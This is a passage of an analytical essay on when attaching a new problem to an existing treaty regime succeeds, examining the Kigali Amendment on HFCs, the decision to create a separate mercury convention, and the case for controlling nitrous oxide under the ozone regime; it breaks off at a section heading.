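# When attaching a new problem to an existing treaty regime succeeds

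## What it means to attach a problem to an existing treaty

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of climate-warming gases, under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty written to protect the ozone layer. The protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals were the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. As the limits tightened, manufacturers moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and then to HFCs, which don't destroy ozone. But HFCs trap heat, and over a century many of them have hundreds or thousands of times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide (The Indian Express, *The Kigali Amendment at 10*, 2026).

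In 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the Protocol should cover HFCs. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15 per cent a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note for the amendment's tenth anniversary by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Most of the growth came from HFCs replacing the ozone-depleting chemicals. After seven years of negotiation and an all-night final session in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties (the states that have joined the treaty) agreed on 15 October 2016 to phase HFCs down. Developed countries must cut production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. Ten countries with very hot climates must cut them by 85 per cent by 2047. The agreement is called a "phase-down" rather than a "phase-out" because some use can continue after the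 last step.

HFCs were the first chemicals under the Protocol that do not themselves deplete ozone. The legal justification came from the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose general duty to protect health and the environment extends to some effects on climate.

### The terms and where they come from

A *regime* is the treaty, rules, decision procedures and bodies through which states govern one area. The ozone regime consists of the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol, the yearly meeting of the parties, several expert panels, and the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for compliance. A *host regime* is an existing regime that takes on a new problem, called the *guest problem*. In Kigali, the ozone regime became the host regime for warming from HFCs. *Attachment* means bringing the guest problem under the host's rules by interpretation, decision,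 annex change, amendment or protocol.

Attachment means putting the rules for a new problem in an existing treaty. It differs from *issue linkage*, in which states negotiate two issues as one package so that gains on one offset losses on the other. States can do either without the other, but at Kigali they did both. Alongside the phase-down, the parties adopted decisions on energy efficiency and asked the Multilateral Fund's executive committee for guidance on the costs of keeping replacement equipment efficient. The Secretariat considers those decisions a key part of the package.

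*Problem-institution fit* is the match between how a problem arises and what an institution can observe, control and pay for. HFCs fit the Montreal Protocol well because they are manufactured and traded internationally, and the Protocol already limited the production and trade of similar products.

*Institutional interplay* is the influence that one international institution has on another's rules or results. In *The Interplay of International Regimes*, the political scientist Olav Schram Stokke (2001) gives an example from the history of the Montreal Protocol. For a time, the World Customs Organization unintentionally hampered the Protocol's trade restrictions because its product codes could not single out goods that contained ozone-depleting substances.

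The last term, *mission creep*, is the gradual spread of an organisation's work beyond its founding purpose. The HFC decision hardly qualifies, since governments took it openly after years of argument, but the later work on energy efficiency comes closer. Although the Amendment sets no binding duty on energy efficiency, the subject became a regular item at the parties' meetings, and between December 2022 and December 2024 the Multilateral Fund set aside $20 million, then $100 million, then $40 million for it. That spending may be sensible, since a more efficient air conditioner can save more emissions than a change of refrigerant, but it serves a third purpose, added after protecting the ozone layer and phasing down HFCs.

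In 1980, the political scientist Ernst Haas asked why governments bundle issues. He distinguished bundles based on shared knowledge of a real connection from those used only as bargaining leverage. Oran Young developed the ideas of fit and interplay from the 1990s onwards. In a 2004 paper on the rules for plant genetic resources, Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the *regime complex*, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. Later scholars have treated hierarchy as a matter of degree.

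Young, as Stokke reports, distinguishes functional links between regimes, where the operation of one influences the effectiveness of the other, from political links, where actors choose to treat both as parts of a larger whole. By 2016 the functional link between ozone and climate was plain, because the HFCs that had replaced ozone-depleting substances were warming the climate. Governments responded by creating a political link, adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. Stokke objects that Young's "political" category also includes regimes that states couple for convenience, with no functional reason. A government that cites Kigali as a precedent should therefore say which kind of coupling it has in mind, since few new problems are by-products of the existing treaty's success.

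### Four tests of success

Stokke argues that scholars of interplay between regimes must say whether they are explaining how a regime forms, how it lasts, or how far it solves its problem, because categories that work for one will probably fail for another. Judgments about whether attaching a problem to a treaty succeeded need to be equally specific, because "the Kigali Amendment worked" can mean at least four things, each supported by different evidence.

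**Adoption of the rule.** The Montreal Protocol's parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, but they are not close to adopting a rule on nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming. In July 2026 Lesotho asked the Protocol's experts only to assess the gas, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty, and then withdrew the request so that African states could consult further. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) records the objections. Bahrain, supported by several other states, argued that a new commitment would put existing work at risk, that many developing economies depend on agriculture, and that other conventions were better suited to the issue. Russia denied that the gas has any connection with atmospheric ozone, contrary to the prevailing science. Closeness of subject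 evidently does not decide what a treaty's parties will accept, since these parties added a group of gases that do not harm ozone and left out one that does.

**Entry into force for the states that matter.** The Amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. But an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification was slow. The parties counted 155 ratifications in October 2023 (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXV/25*, 2023), 160 a year later (*Decision XXXVI/21*, 2024) and 169 in November 2025 (*Decision XXXVII/17*, 2025). By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. Each of the Protocol's earlier amendments has 197 ratifications.

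The 22 absent parties include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, but no member of the G7 and neither China nor India. The Amendment is therefore closer to full coverage when parties are weighted by the size of their economies than when they are counted equally. The count also leaves out the difficulty of joining late. The Amendment entered into force for Azerbaijan only in 2026, and its delegates then had to ask the other parties how to establish a baseline and fit in control measures on a timetable that had started years before.

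Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the final version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) briefing. In developing countries the fall began in 2023.

Two years of falling totals are not enough to show what caused that early fall. Most developing countries' first obligation, a freeze, began only in 2024, and the ten hot-climate countries have none until 2028. The Secretariat's draft calls the early decline a significant achievement. It may be one, if firms acted ahead of limits they knew were coming, or if the preparatory projects that the Multilateral Fund had approved in 141 countries had an effect. But most developing countries' limits depend partly on how much they used in 2020–2022, so importers had a motive to buy heavily in those years, and part of the later drop could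 be a return to normal.

Most of the data come from governments, but air measurements provide an independent check. The two disagree for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant chemical. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) puts the difference between the emissions that experts can account for and those they infer from air measurements at 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. HFC-23 warms the climate more than 14,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, so the unexplained amount equals at least 134 to 186 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The experts found that the two figures diverged widely from 2015 onwards, before the parties met in Kigali. The Amendment therefore did not cause the discrepancy, but it has not eliminated it in the ten years since.

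**The host still does its original job.** The record is good so far. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Protocol has overseen the phase-out of 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances and that the ozone layer is on a path to recovery. NOAA's page for the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* lists the core report of the next full assessment for the end of 2026.

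Funding is the most likely source of trouble. The Multilateral Fund pays for both the last stage of the HCFC phase-out, due by 2030, and the HFC phase-down, so the old problem and the new one draw on the same money. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the Protocol's economic panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.230–1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. Of that, $360 million is new and the rest is left over from the previous period. Donor governments had disputed the estimate beforehand, and the leftover money gives their objection some support. Australia and the United States said that the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The shortfall is a warning, and it would count as a failure of this test if HCFC deadlines began to slip.

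A host treaty's purpose can change even while its institutions work well. The UN Industrial Development Organization, one of the agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, praised a "continued shift of the Protocol from ozone protection towards climate action" in a statement published by Zawya, *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. A comparable change went much further in the whaling regime, where the 1986 moratorium turned a body for conserving and using whales into one for preserving them.

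The tests can also be judged only at different times. Adoption takes a night, ratification takes a decade or more, and the last reduction under Kigali is due in 2047. An attachment can pass the first test and stall at the second, as Kigali has in 22 states. It can also change behaviour before its duties bind anyone, or meet its own aim while harming the host treaty. A single verdict hides these differences, and someone who wants to copy Kigali needs to know which of these results is worth copying.

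### The counterfactual question

An attachment could pass all four tests and still be the wrong choice if it would have been better to negotiate a new treaty, use a different host treaty, or have no treaty on the problem at all.

The case that Kigali is better than no treaty rests on projections. Without the Amendment, the Secretariat reports, HFC emissions would nearly have tripled, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The agreed schedule should prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by then. The familiar figure of 0.3–0.5°C of warming avoided by 2100 is also the difference between two modelled futures, one with HFC controls and one without, and it assumes that every party complies in full. The true benefit is smaller to the extent that governments and firms would have acted anyway. Some already were, including the European Union, which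 had legislated its own phase-down in 2014. Yet HFC use was still growing by 10% or more each year when the parties met in Kigali, so voluntary and regional action had clearly not been enough by then.

Attaching HFCs to the Montreal Protocol saved governments the work of building new institutions, but it did not save negotiating time. Governments opened talks on the original ozone agreements in 1981 and adopted the Protocol six years later, in 1987. The Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, took seven years. The comparison is rough, because the 1987 text restricted only some CFCs and halons and gave developing countries a grace period, while Kigali set schedules for everyone. A new HFC treaty would have needed its own fund, expert panels, reporting system and compliance committee, and would have started with no members. The Amendment had all of these institutions from its first day, along with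 nearly 200 parties that already knew how to use them.

The UN climate convention was the obvious alternative for HFCs because they are a climate problem, but it works by controlling emissions. The Ozone Secretariat judges that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better, because substitutes existed for many uses. The Secretariat has an interest in defending its own treaty, but its argument can be accepted on its merits, since a chemical is much easier to measure at the factory than as it leaks from millions of air conditioners.

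The fair way to judge how an added problem has affected a treaty regime is to compare the regime with its probable future without that problem. The regime's past is a poor guide to that future. Without HFCs, the ozone regime's Multilateral Fund would be approaching the end of its main work in 2030, and donors might have cut their payments sooner, so the strain on the Fund doesn't by itself show that adding HFCs left the regime worse off.

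### The order of the decisions

Someone deciding whether to attach a problem to an existing treaty can order the questions so that a bad idea is exposed early. The first question is whether to attach the problem at all, rather than use existing rules as they stand, replace an institution or create one. The second is whether the host treaty's tools fit the problem, which includes counting substitutes and producers, because diplomacy cannot make up for a rule that nobody can apply. Only then is it worth asking whether the needed states belong to the host, how they take decisions, and what bargain might win over those that object. The next questions are how the attachment would affect neighbouring regimes, which legal route to use, and what the host stands to lose, including the chance that the new purpose displaces the old one. The answers have to be weighed together, since strength on one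 point does not always make up for weakness on another. The same order works for problems other than chemicals, including the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

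## Deciding whether to use, adapt, replace or create an institution

A government that faces a new international problem can *use* the institution that already handles such matters, *select* a different one, *change* the rules of an existing one, or *create* a new one. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal arrange these options in that order and explain why states seldom reach the later ones. They built the model on the history of trade institutions since the nineteenth century, but they expect it to hold in other fields.

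### From the obvious forum to a new one

**Use.** Governments already have an obvious place to take most new problems, which some political scientists call the focal institution. They refer an unknown virus, as SARS once was, to the World Health Organization, and usually take a threat to global security first to the UN Security Council. Using an existing institution takes little extra work because its rules, staff and members are in place, but it may handle the problem badly.

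Sometimes states can select from several institutions that could handle a problem. The United States, Canada and Mexico could bring a trade dispute either under the North American Free Trade Agreement or to the World Trade Organization. This choice adds a disagreement over the venue, since each side prefers the forum whose rules favour it.

**Change.** If no existing forum fits the problem well enough, states can revise the higher-order rules of an existing one, such as those in its founding treaty. They must then persuade members who were content with the old rules, and the talks may reopen bargains that members thought were settled.

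Building a new institution, or replacing an old one outright, is the last option. States rarely do it, and mostly after a breakdown or major crisis, as when they founded the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO after the Second World War. They have to set up everything at once, and the whole effort can fail, as it did with the International Trade Organization, which governments planned in the same years but never established. Even successful efforts can be slow. Merchants in Egypt were calling for an international system to settle trade disputes by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Mixed Courts created to meet that demand did not open until 1876.

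Attaching a new problem to a treaty can fall under more than one of these headings. Adding a substance to a treaty's list through the treaty's existing procedure counts as use. The Kigali Amendment counts as change because the parties revised the treaty itself. Adopting a protocol comes close to creation because a protocol is legally a separate treaty that states must join separately. Jupille and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their categories are not sharp.

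Jupille and colleagues think states stop early because governments rarely know enough to estimate what every option would eventually yield and work back to the best first move, as a planner does in standard decision theory. In their account, decision-makers are *boundedly rational*, meaning that they have limited information and limited capacity to use it. They therefore start with the existing arrangement and look further only if it is not good enough. This is called *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that passes a minimum standard.

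Suppose a foreign ministry needs a result worth at least 5, and the net value would be 6 for the existing forum, 8 for an amended treaty and 9 for a new treaty. A fully informed planner would choose the new treaty. A satisficing ministry that considers the options in that order would stay with the existing forum and never evaluate the other two. If the existing forum were worth only 4, the ministry would move on to the amended treaty and stop there, still without examining the new treaty.

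*International institutional choice* (2013), the book's theory chapter, therefore predicts that, in general, the worse existing institutions suit a problem, the more demanding and risky the strategy states will adopt. Limited foresight may cause governments to miss a joint gain that they could easily have reached with fuller information. It may also help them agree, because they bargain less hard when they can't work out in advance who will gain more from the deal.

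A state's minimum standard is hard to observe, so an analyst may simply assume that the state stopped searching because an option met that standard, and then no choice could count against the model. The model also describes only what states do, so the fact that governments habitually settle for the first tolerable forum is no reason to think that forum is a good one. For a decision-maker, the sequence is most useful as a warning about which options probably went unexamined.

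### Spillovers between issues

The four-step model explains how far states search, but it explains less about which two problems belong together. *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) addresses that question. States often disagree about how much cooperation on each issue is worth, and the paper examines when such states will integrate two regimes and when they will keep them apart.

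Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative *spillovers* encourage states to integrate regimes, whereas the conventional view is that positive ones do too. A spillover is negative when cooperation on one issue hinders states' goals on another, and positive when it helps them. In their account, states merge regimes to limit the damage that one does to the other, but see little need to merge them for benefits they already receive.

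Suppose, again with invented payoffs, that one group of states cares about issue A and another about issue B. Before any spillover, the A group's own regime is worth 10 to it, and the B group's is worth 8 to it. Integrating the regimes lowers each group's payoff by 1 because of the extra negotiation and administration. With a negative spillover, the policy the A group would choose on its own lowers the B group's payoff by 6. An integrated regime would require a cleaner policy, which lowers the A group's payoff by 2 and does not harm the B group. With a positive spillover, the policy the A group would choose on its own raises the B group's payoff by 3.

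| Spillover from A to B | Arrangement | A group | B group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Separate regimes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Negative | Integrated regime | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Positive | Separate regimes | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Positive | Integrated regime | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With a negative spillover, integration raises the total from 12 to 14. The A group loses 3, so it will refuse unless someone pays it, but the B group gains 5 and can afford to. A payment of 4 would leave the A group with 11 and the B group with 3, both more than before. With a positive spillover, the B group already gets its benefit without integration. Integration lowers the total from 21 to 19, so no payment could make both groups better off.

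An economist would object to the argument that positive spillovers do not lead to integration, because people also produce too little of something when the benefits go to others. Suppose the A group could adopt a stronger policy that lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised the B group's by 5. Integration would then raise the total in the positive case from 21 to 23, and the B group would have good reason to seek it. The argument is therefore weaker where someone must give something up to increase the benefit than where the benefit arrives without extra effort.

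Johnson and Urpelainen tested the theory on environmental regimes, comparing how far states had integrated them or kept them separate. Environmental regimes suit this test because researchers can often trace a physical spillover from one problem to another. The test doesn't establish whether the pattern holds for arms control or finance, where problems are linked by money and politics.

HFCs look like a clear case of a negative spillover, and governments responded at Kigali with integration, as the theory predicts. But the conventional view predicts integration after either kind of spillover, so the Kigali Amendment alone can't show which view is right.

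The earlier history of the ozone treaty is better evidence. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out had been helping the climate since the late 1980s. That positive spillover did not lead governments to join the two regimes. They moved a piece of climate policy into the ozone treaty only when the treaty's side effects became harmful. This sequence supports Johnson and Urpelainen, but not conclusively, because by 2016 industry also had substitutes for many uses of HFCs, which made a deal easier regardless of spillovers. Even at Kigali, governments did not merge the regimes. They left the climate convention as it was and moved only the rule that dealt with the damage.

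### Mercury: an attachment considered and declined

Mercury is a toxic metal that harms the developing brain and travels round the world through air and water. Coal burning and small-scale gold mining are major sources. Governments studied in detail whether to add mercury to an existing treaty and decided against it.

Governments first addressed mercury through an existing body, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Its governing council ordered a global assessment in 2001, called for national action in 2003, and from 2005 expanded UNEP's mercury programme and encouraged voluntary partnerships. The council set up a working group only in 2007, to compare stronger voluntary measures with new or existing treaties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 November 2007* (2007) records that the group, at its first meeting in Bangkok that November, asked for studies of a free-standing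 convention, a new protocol to the Stockholm Convention, and voluntary measures.

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic carbon-based chemicals such as the insecticide DDT that last for years and build up in living things. It was the natural candidate for a host. UNEP's *Report on implementation options, including legal, procedural and logistical aspects* (2008) compared it with the alternatives.

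There was a case for regulating mercury through a protocol to the Stockholm Convention. Mercury is an element, not an organic compound, but mercury released in any form can turn into methylmercury in the environment, which is organic and toxic and accumulates in fish. The convention's parties have a general power to take whatever further action its objectives require, so they could have argued that protecting people from methylmercury meant controlling all the mercury it comes from. A protocol could also have used the convention's arrangements for reporting, technical help and finance, and it would automatically have been covered by the plan to coordinate the convention with the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and the Rotterdam Convention on trade in dangerous chemicals.

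One difficulty was that some parties might have insisted on first listing methylmercury through the convention's ordinary procedure. The scientific case for listing it was good but imperfect, because it did not meet the standard tests of persistence in water, soil or sediment, although its half-life in fish ranged from 130 to 1,030 days. A protocol covering only direct releases of methylmercury would have been legally easier but nearly useless, since those releases are a small part of the problem.

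Procedure was also an obstacle. The Stockholm parties would have had to agree by consensus even to open talks. UNEP's governing council could invite them to do so but could not put the item on their agenda. A party had to request that at least six weeks ahead. The parties met every two years, so a failure to decide in May 2009 could have delayed the talks by two years. States outside the convention could have joined some of the discussion, but they could not have taken part in formal decisions unless the parties changed their rules. UNEP also expected the subject to crowd out the convention's other work, including listing new pollutants, and to create pressure to reopen the treaty.

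A free-standing mercury treaty would avoid most of these problems. UNEP's governing council could start the negotiations itself, and all states could take part. A new treaty would also take time and money, however. The Stockholm Convention had needed almost six years from its first negotiating session to its entry into force, and a mercury treaty would need its own institutions and add another agreement to a crowded field. UNEP had some stake in the choice, since its own council would launch a free-standing process but could only send an invitation to the Stockholm parties. Still, the convention's consensus requirement and the doubt about its scope existed regardless of UNEP's interest.

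The Zero Mercury Working Group, a coalition of environmental organisations, reached the same conclusion for the same reasons: the scope was unclear, and the extra task would distract the Stockholm parties from their existing work. In a set of talking points, the group added that a protocol might be open only to Stockholm parties.

In Nairobi in October 2008, governments dropped proposals for protocols to the Stockholm, Basel and Rotterdam conventions with little dispute, "for lack of sponsors", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–10 October 2008* (2008). About 90 countries, including the members of the European Union and the African group, wanted a free-standing treaty. Argentina, China, India, Mexico and the United States preferred voluntary measures, but their positions differed widely. India and Mexico would accept nothing binding, while China was willing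 to consider a narrow treaty later. Argentina came closest to supporting attachment, since it wanted to extend existing treaties and opposed negotiating a new one.

The group sent the governing council two options, a free-standing treaty and voluntary measures. In its paper for the council's meeting, the Zero Mercury Working Group (2009) wrote that the group that sent these options had concluded that a free-standing treaty was better than a Stockholm protocol. This was roughly the view of the states that supported a binding treaty, but the states that wanted voluntary measures had endorsed neither a free-standing treaty nor a protocol.

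In February 2009 the council chose a free-standing binding treaty, after the new Obama administration had reversed the American position. Negotiations opened in June 2010. In October 2013 governments adopted the Minamata Convention on Mercury, named after the Japanese city where a chemical factory had poisoned thousands of people. It entered into force in August 2017, about seven years after the first session. The Stockholm Convention had taken a year less, so the warnings about delay were sound. But open membership soon brought in the United States, which had signed the Stockholm Convention without ratifying it and in 2013 became the first state to join the mercury treaty.

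Even when states create a new treaty, they have to decide how it will relate to existing ones, as the mercury negotiators did. In its comments on the draft for the third session, the Zero Mercury Working Group noted a proposed clause under which the new treaty would not affect rights and duties under other treaties. Negotiators of the Stockholm Convention had rejected similar language.

The long trial of voluntary measures before 2007 and the slow search that followed are what Jupille and colleagues would expect. Their model fits the next stage less well, because governments compared the remaining options side by side and created an institution without a great crisis driving them to it. The model also ranks creating an institution as harder than changing one, which was true of the process as a whole but not of its first step. Opening talks on a change to the Stockholm regime required the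 consent of all its parties, while opening talks on a new treaty required a decision by a council that was about to meet anyway.

Mercury fits the spillover theory fairly well. Its links with persistent organic pollutants were mostly positive, through shared waste rules, regional centres and reporting, and the European Union pointed out that existing coordination among the chemicals treaties could extend to a mercury agreement. Governments could therefore get the benefits of cooperation without attaching mercury to the Stockholm Convention, and had little reason to accept the drawbacks of attaching it. But the delegates' own arguments were about scope and procedure, and would have counted against a Stockholm protocol even if the spillovers had been negative.

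### Low-cost institutions

Governments can set up a partnership, a network of regulators or a voluntary code with no treaty, no ratification and a handful of staff, and they can leave it as easily as they joined. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude call these *low-cost institutions*. For a government that finds its existing forums inadequate, creating one may be easier than amending an old treaty. The model puts creation last on the assumption that each step takes more effort than the one before, which may not hold in such cases.

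The mercury talks produced three candidates: an expanded version of UNEP's existing programme, a mercury arrangement under the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (a voluntary global framework for chemicals policy), and a new body proposed by the United States. The United States promised immediate action, broad participation and a light structure. The working group listed similar advantages but also serious disadvantages: unreliable funding, no enforcement, and possibly scattered efforts. Voluntary arrangements can also be slow. UNEP estimated that the chemicals framework would need up to three years to adopt a mercury arrangement, and doubted that it could carry one out.

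Trade in mercury was the hardest part of the problem to handle through voluntary measures. A country that restricts imports to protect health or the environment has a weak case unless a multilateral agreement supports the restriction, and several delegations in Nairobi thought that only a binding treaty could regulate the mercury trade. The Natural Resources Defense Council also disputed the claim that voluntary schemes attract more countries than treaties do.

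An informal body works best when governments do not yet know what rule they want. The procedure of *prior informed consent*, under which an exporter of a hazardous chemical needs the importing country's agreement, began as a voluntary scheme of UNEP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Governments had not yet agreed whether it should be binding, how it should work or what it should cover. They tried it first and later made it law in the Rotterdam Convention. But a trial can become a way of putting off the decision. In 2008, campaigners for a mercury treaty complained that four years of voluntary work had not raised enough money. They had an interest in saying so, but a few months later UNEP's governing council also came to support a binding treaty.

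### Signs of choosing from habit

Using a familiar institution is often sensible, and there is no need to compare alternatives before reporting a new virus to the World Health Organization. But familiarity is sometimes used in place of an argument. One sign of this is a proposal that names a treaty but no specific rule. Its supporters can explain why the Montreal Protocol is admirable, but not which activity the proposal would limit, how the limit would be measured, or who would check compliance.

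Another sign that a government has stopped at the first acceptable option is that nobody has examined the alternatives in comparable detail. Its officials may believe they have compared the options when they have a forty-page plan for their favoured host and one dismissive paragraph on everything else. For mercury, by contrast, UNEP's secretariat set out who could start the talks under each option, who could join them and what might delay them.

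General complaints about the number of treaties also deserve suspicion. In Nairobi, China wanted to avoid new mechanisms where possible, and Mexico warned that a binding treaty would fragment the work on mercury. Another institution does have costs, but this argument applies equally to every new problem and every possible host, so it can't show that a particular host is suitable. Promised savings from shared offices or joint reporting can't show this either, if two separate bodies could arrange them by agreement.

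A strained legal argument for using an existing treaty is a warning sign. If a problem falls within the treaty's scope only through one of its by-products, as mercury did through methylmercury, members can dispute every later step by arguing that the problem is outside that scope. It also helps to ask which member would put the proposal on the agenda and defend it. Three existing conventions could in theory have been used for mercury, but by the end of the week-long meeting in Nairobi no government was prepared to sponsor using any of them.

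## Matching the problem to the host's tools

Finding a sponsor and a legal argument for a host treaty still leaves open whether the host's rules would work on the new problem. Oran Young's idea of fit is about this: the same rule can succeed on one problem and fail on another, depending on how well it matches the natural and social system it governs. In that general form the idea is hard to use, because anyone can explain a past success as good fit and a past failure as bad fit. It is more useful as a set of questions that someone can answer before deciding:

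- What activity causes the problem, and who carries it out?
- Where is the control point?
- Can the host measure the right quantity there?
- Do the host's penalties and money reach the people who would have to change?
- Do its targets, reports and budgets run on a timetable that suits the problem?

Whether a treaty's tools fit a new problem depends largely on the *control point*, the stage of an activity at which governments can apply a rule and check it. A factory or a border crossing can be a control point only if most of what causes the problem passes through it, the amount counted there rises and falls with the harm, and someone other than the regulated firm can verify the count.

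The ozone regime allows an unusually close comparison because its parties have considered both HFCs and nitrous oxide using the same expert panels, fund and sanctions. They control only HFCs, although nitrous oxide is the one that depletes ozone. The regime's general quality can't explain this difference, since both gases came before the same regime. But different groups profit from each gas, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of those interests from how well each problem fits the regime's tools.

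### HFCs at the factory and the border

For most substances, the Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption rather than emissions. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. For HFCs, the calculation multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming it causes over a century relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide. A country that makes 100 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, imports 50 and exports 30 has consumed 120 tonnes. The Protocol gives this gas a value of 1,430, so the country's consumption counts as 171,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

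The HFC-134a that leaks from air conditioners is made in factories and, in most countries, imported. Governments can count it at both points using production records, import licences and customs papers. The small number of producers makes counting easier.

The Protocol's penalties act at the same places. In November 2025 the parties suspended a country's right to trade HCFCs with them for the first time, in this case North Korea's, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The penalty withholds the same kind of product that the rule limits. The Multilateral Fund can also find the people who need help. The Ozone Secretariat reports that by October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a total of $174.5 million, an average of just under $2 million each. The timetable also suits the problem, because limits that fall in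 steps over two decades let owners replace equipment as it wears out.

Goods still get past this control point. In July 2026 the African group asked for better tracking of controlled substances and common procedures for handling seizures. Canada, the European Union and others wanted to encourage licensing systems that also cover recycled substances, re-exports and free trade zones. In November the parties postponed a decision until the following year. Despite these gaps, the system already counts the right thing, so governments are better placed than they would be with nitrous oxide.

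### What nitrous oxide does and where it comes from

*A post-Kyoto partner*, published in 2013 by Kanter, Mauzerall and colleagues, makes a detailed case for bringing nitrous oxide into the ozone regime. The gas lasts about 119 years in the atmosphere. In the stratosphere, about 10 per cent of it reacts with energetic oxygen atoms to form nitric oxide. Nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide then break down ozone in a cycle that regenerates them, so one molecule can destroy many ozone molecules.

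The *ozone depletion potential* of a gas is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of it destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs. Nitrous oxide has a potential of about 0.02. That is low, but the Protocol already controls HCFC-123, which has a similar value. The total damage from nitrous oxide is large because people emit so much of it. They emit 8.6–12.9 million tonnes a year (5.5–8.2 million tonnes measured as nitrogen), which destroys roughly as much ozone as 170,000–260,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

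In 2008, nitrous oxide emissions weighted in this way were about double those of CFC-11. By the same measure, nitrous oxide ranked fourth among ozone-depleting substances when CFC emissions peaked and ranks first today. Its weighted emissions could reach a third of the CFC peak by 2050. A UN assessment from November 2024 also identifies it as the most important ozone-depleting substance now being emitted, according to EIN Presswire's *Rise in nitrous oxide emissions endangers pathway to 1.5°C, the ozone layer* (2024).

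Ozone should eventually return to its pre-1980 level even if nitrous oxide emissions continue, according to projections that Kanter and colleagues accept. They still argue for action because the parties have often paid to speed up recovery, and because 1980 is a lenient benchmark, since people had already damaged the ozone layer by then. Their case is reasonable, but less urgent than the case for controlling CFCs was in 1987.

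The sources explain most of the difficulty. Their estimates, from 2013, were these:

| Source | Share of nitrous oxide | Ways to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 62–84% of human emissions | Less surplus nitrogen, better matched to what crops need |
| Vehicles and power stations | 8–14% of global emissions | Catalysts, with cuts of about 70–80% |
| Burning of forests and farm waste | 8–9% of global emissions | Burning less land, preventing wildfires |
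| Nitric and adipic acid production | Under 4% of global emissions | Catalytic treatment, with cuts of up to 98% |

The shares don't add up exactly because they come from several inventories with different bases. But agriculture dominates in all of them, and the 2024 assessment names synthetic fertiliser and manure as the main causes. Soils, oceans and other natural sources release 10.2 million tonnes of nitrogen a year as nitrous oxide, more than all human activity does. The atmosphere breaks down only about 13.3 million tonnes a year, so the concentration keeps rising.

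### The case for using the ozone regime

When Kanter and colleagues wrote, the only treaty with targets covering nitrous oxide was the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement whose first round of commitments had just expired. They asked whether the parties to the ozone regime could use its existing institutions for nitrous oxide, but said they were not endorsing the idea.

They argue that the parties could legally control nitrous oxide either by amending the Montreal Protocol to list it or by adopting a separate protocol under the Vienna Convention. Neither treaty defines an ozone-depleting substance, so no definition excludes the gas. The Convention names nitrous oxide in an annex of chemicals that may modify the ozone layer. It also commits parties to act against human activities that are likely to cause harm by changing the layer, and that duty covers by-products as well as products.

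The general duty to prevent harm to the ozone layer is a stronger basis for controlling nitrous oxide than the annex, and it applies to nitrous oxide more directly than it did to HFCs. The annex deals with research and observation, and it also names carbon dioxide and methane. If being named there were enough, the ozone parties could claim authority over much of climate policy.

The climate treaties would not have been an obstacle. The climate convention directs its parties to use the services of other competent international bodies, and in the Kyoto Protocol they left emissions from international aviation and shipping to the UN agencies for those industries. Kanter and colleagues suggested adding clauses to both treaties to prevent conflicts of authority. They thought this would be easiest before governments finished the next climate agreement, then due in 2015, so that part of their argument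 no longer applies.

They also point out that controlling nitrous oxide would have benefits well beyond protecting the ozone layer. A single atom of reactive nitrogen can pass from ammonia in the air to nitrate in a river and then to nitrous oxide, so using less nitrogen reduces several kinds of pollution at once. The 2024 assessment estimates that ambitious cuts could prevent up to 20 million premature deaths by 2050 through cleaner air. But most of those gains lie outside the ozone treaty's purpose. They are a reason for governments to manage nitrogen better, but they don't establish that the Montreal Protocol is the right place to do it.

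### Fertiliser as a control point

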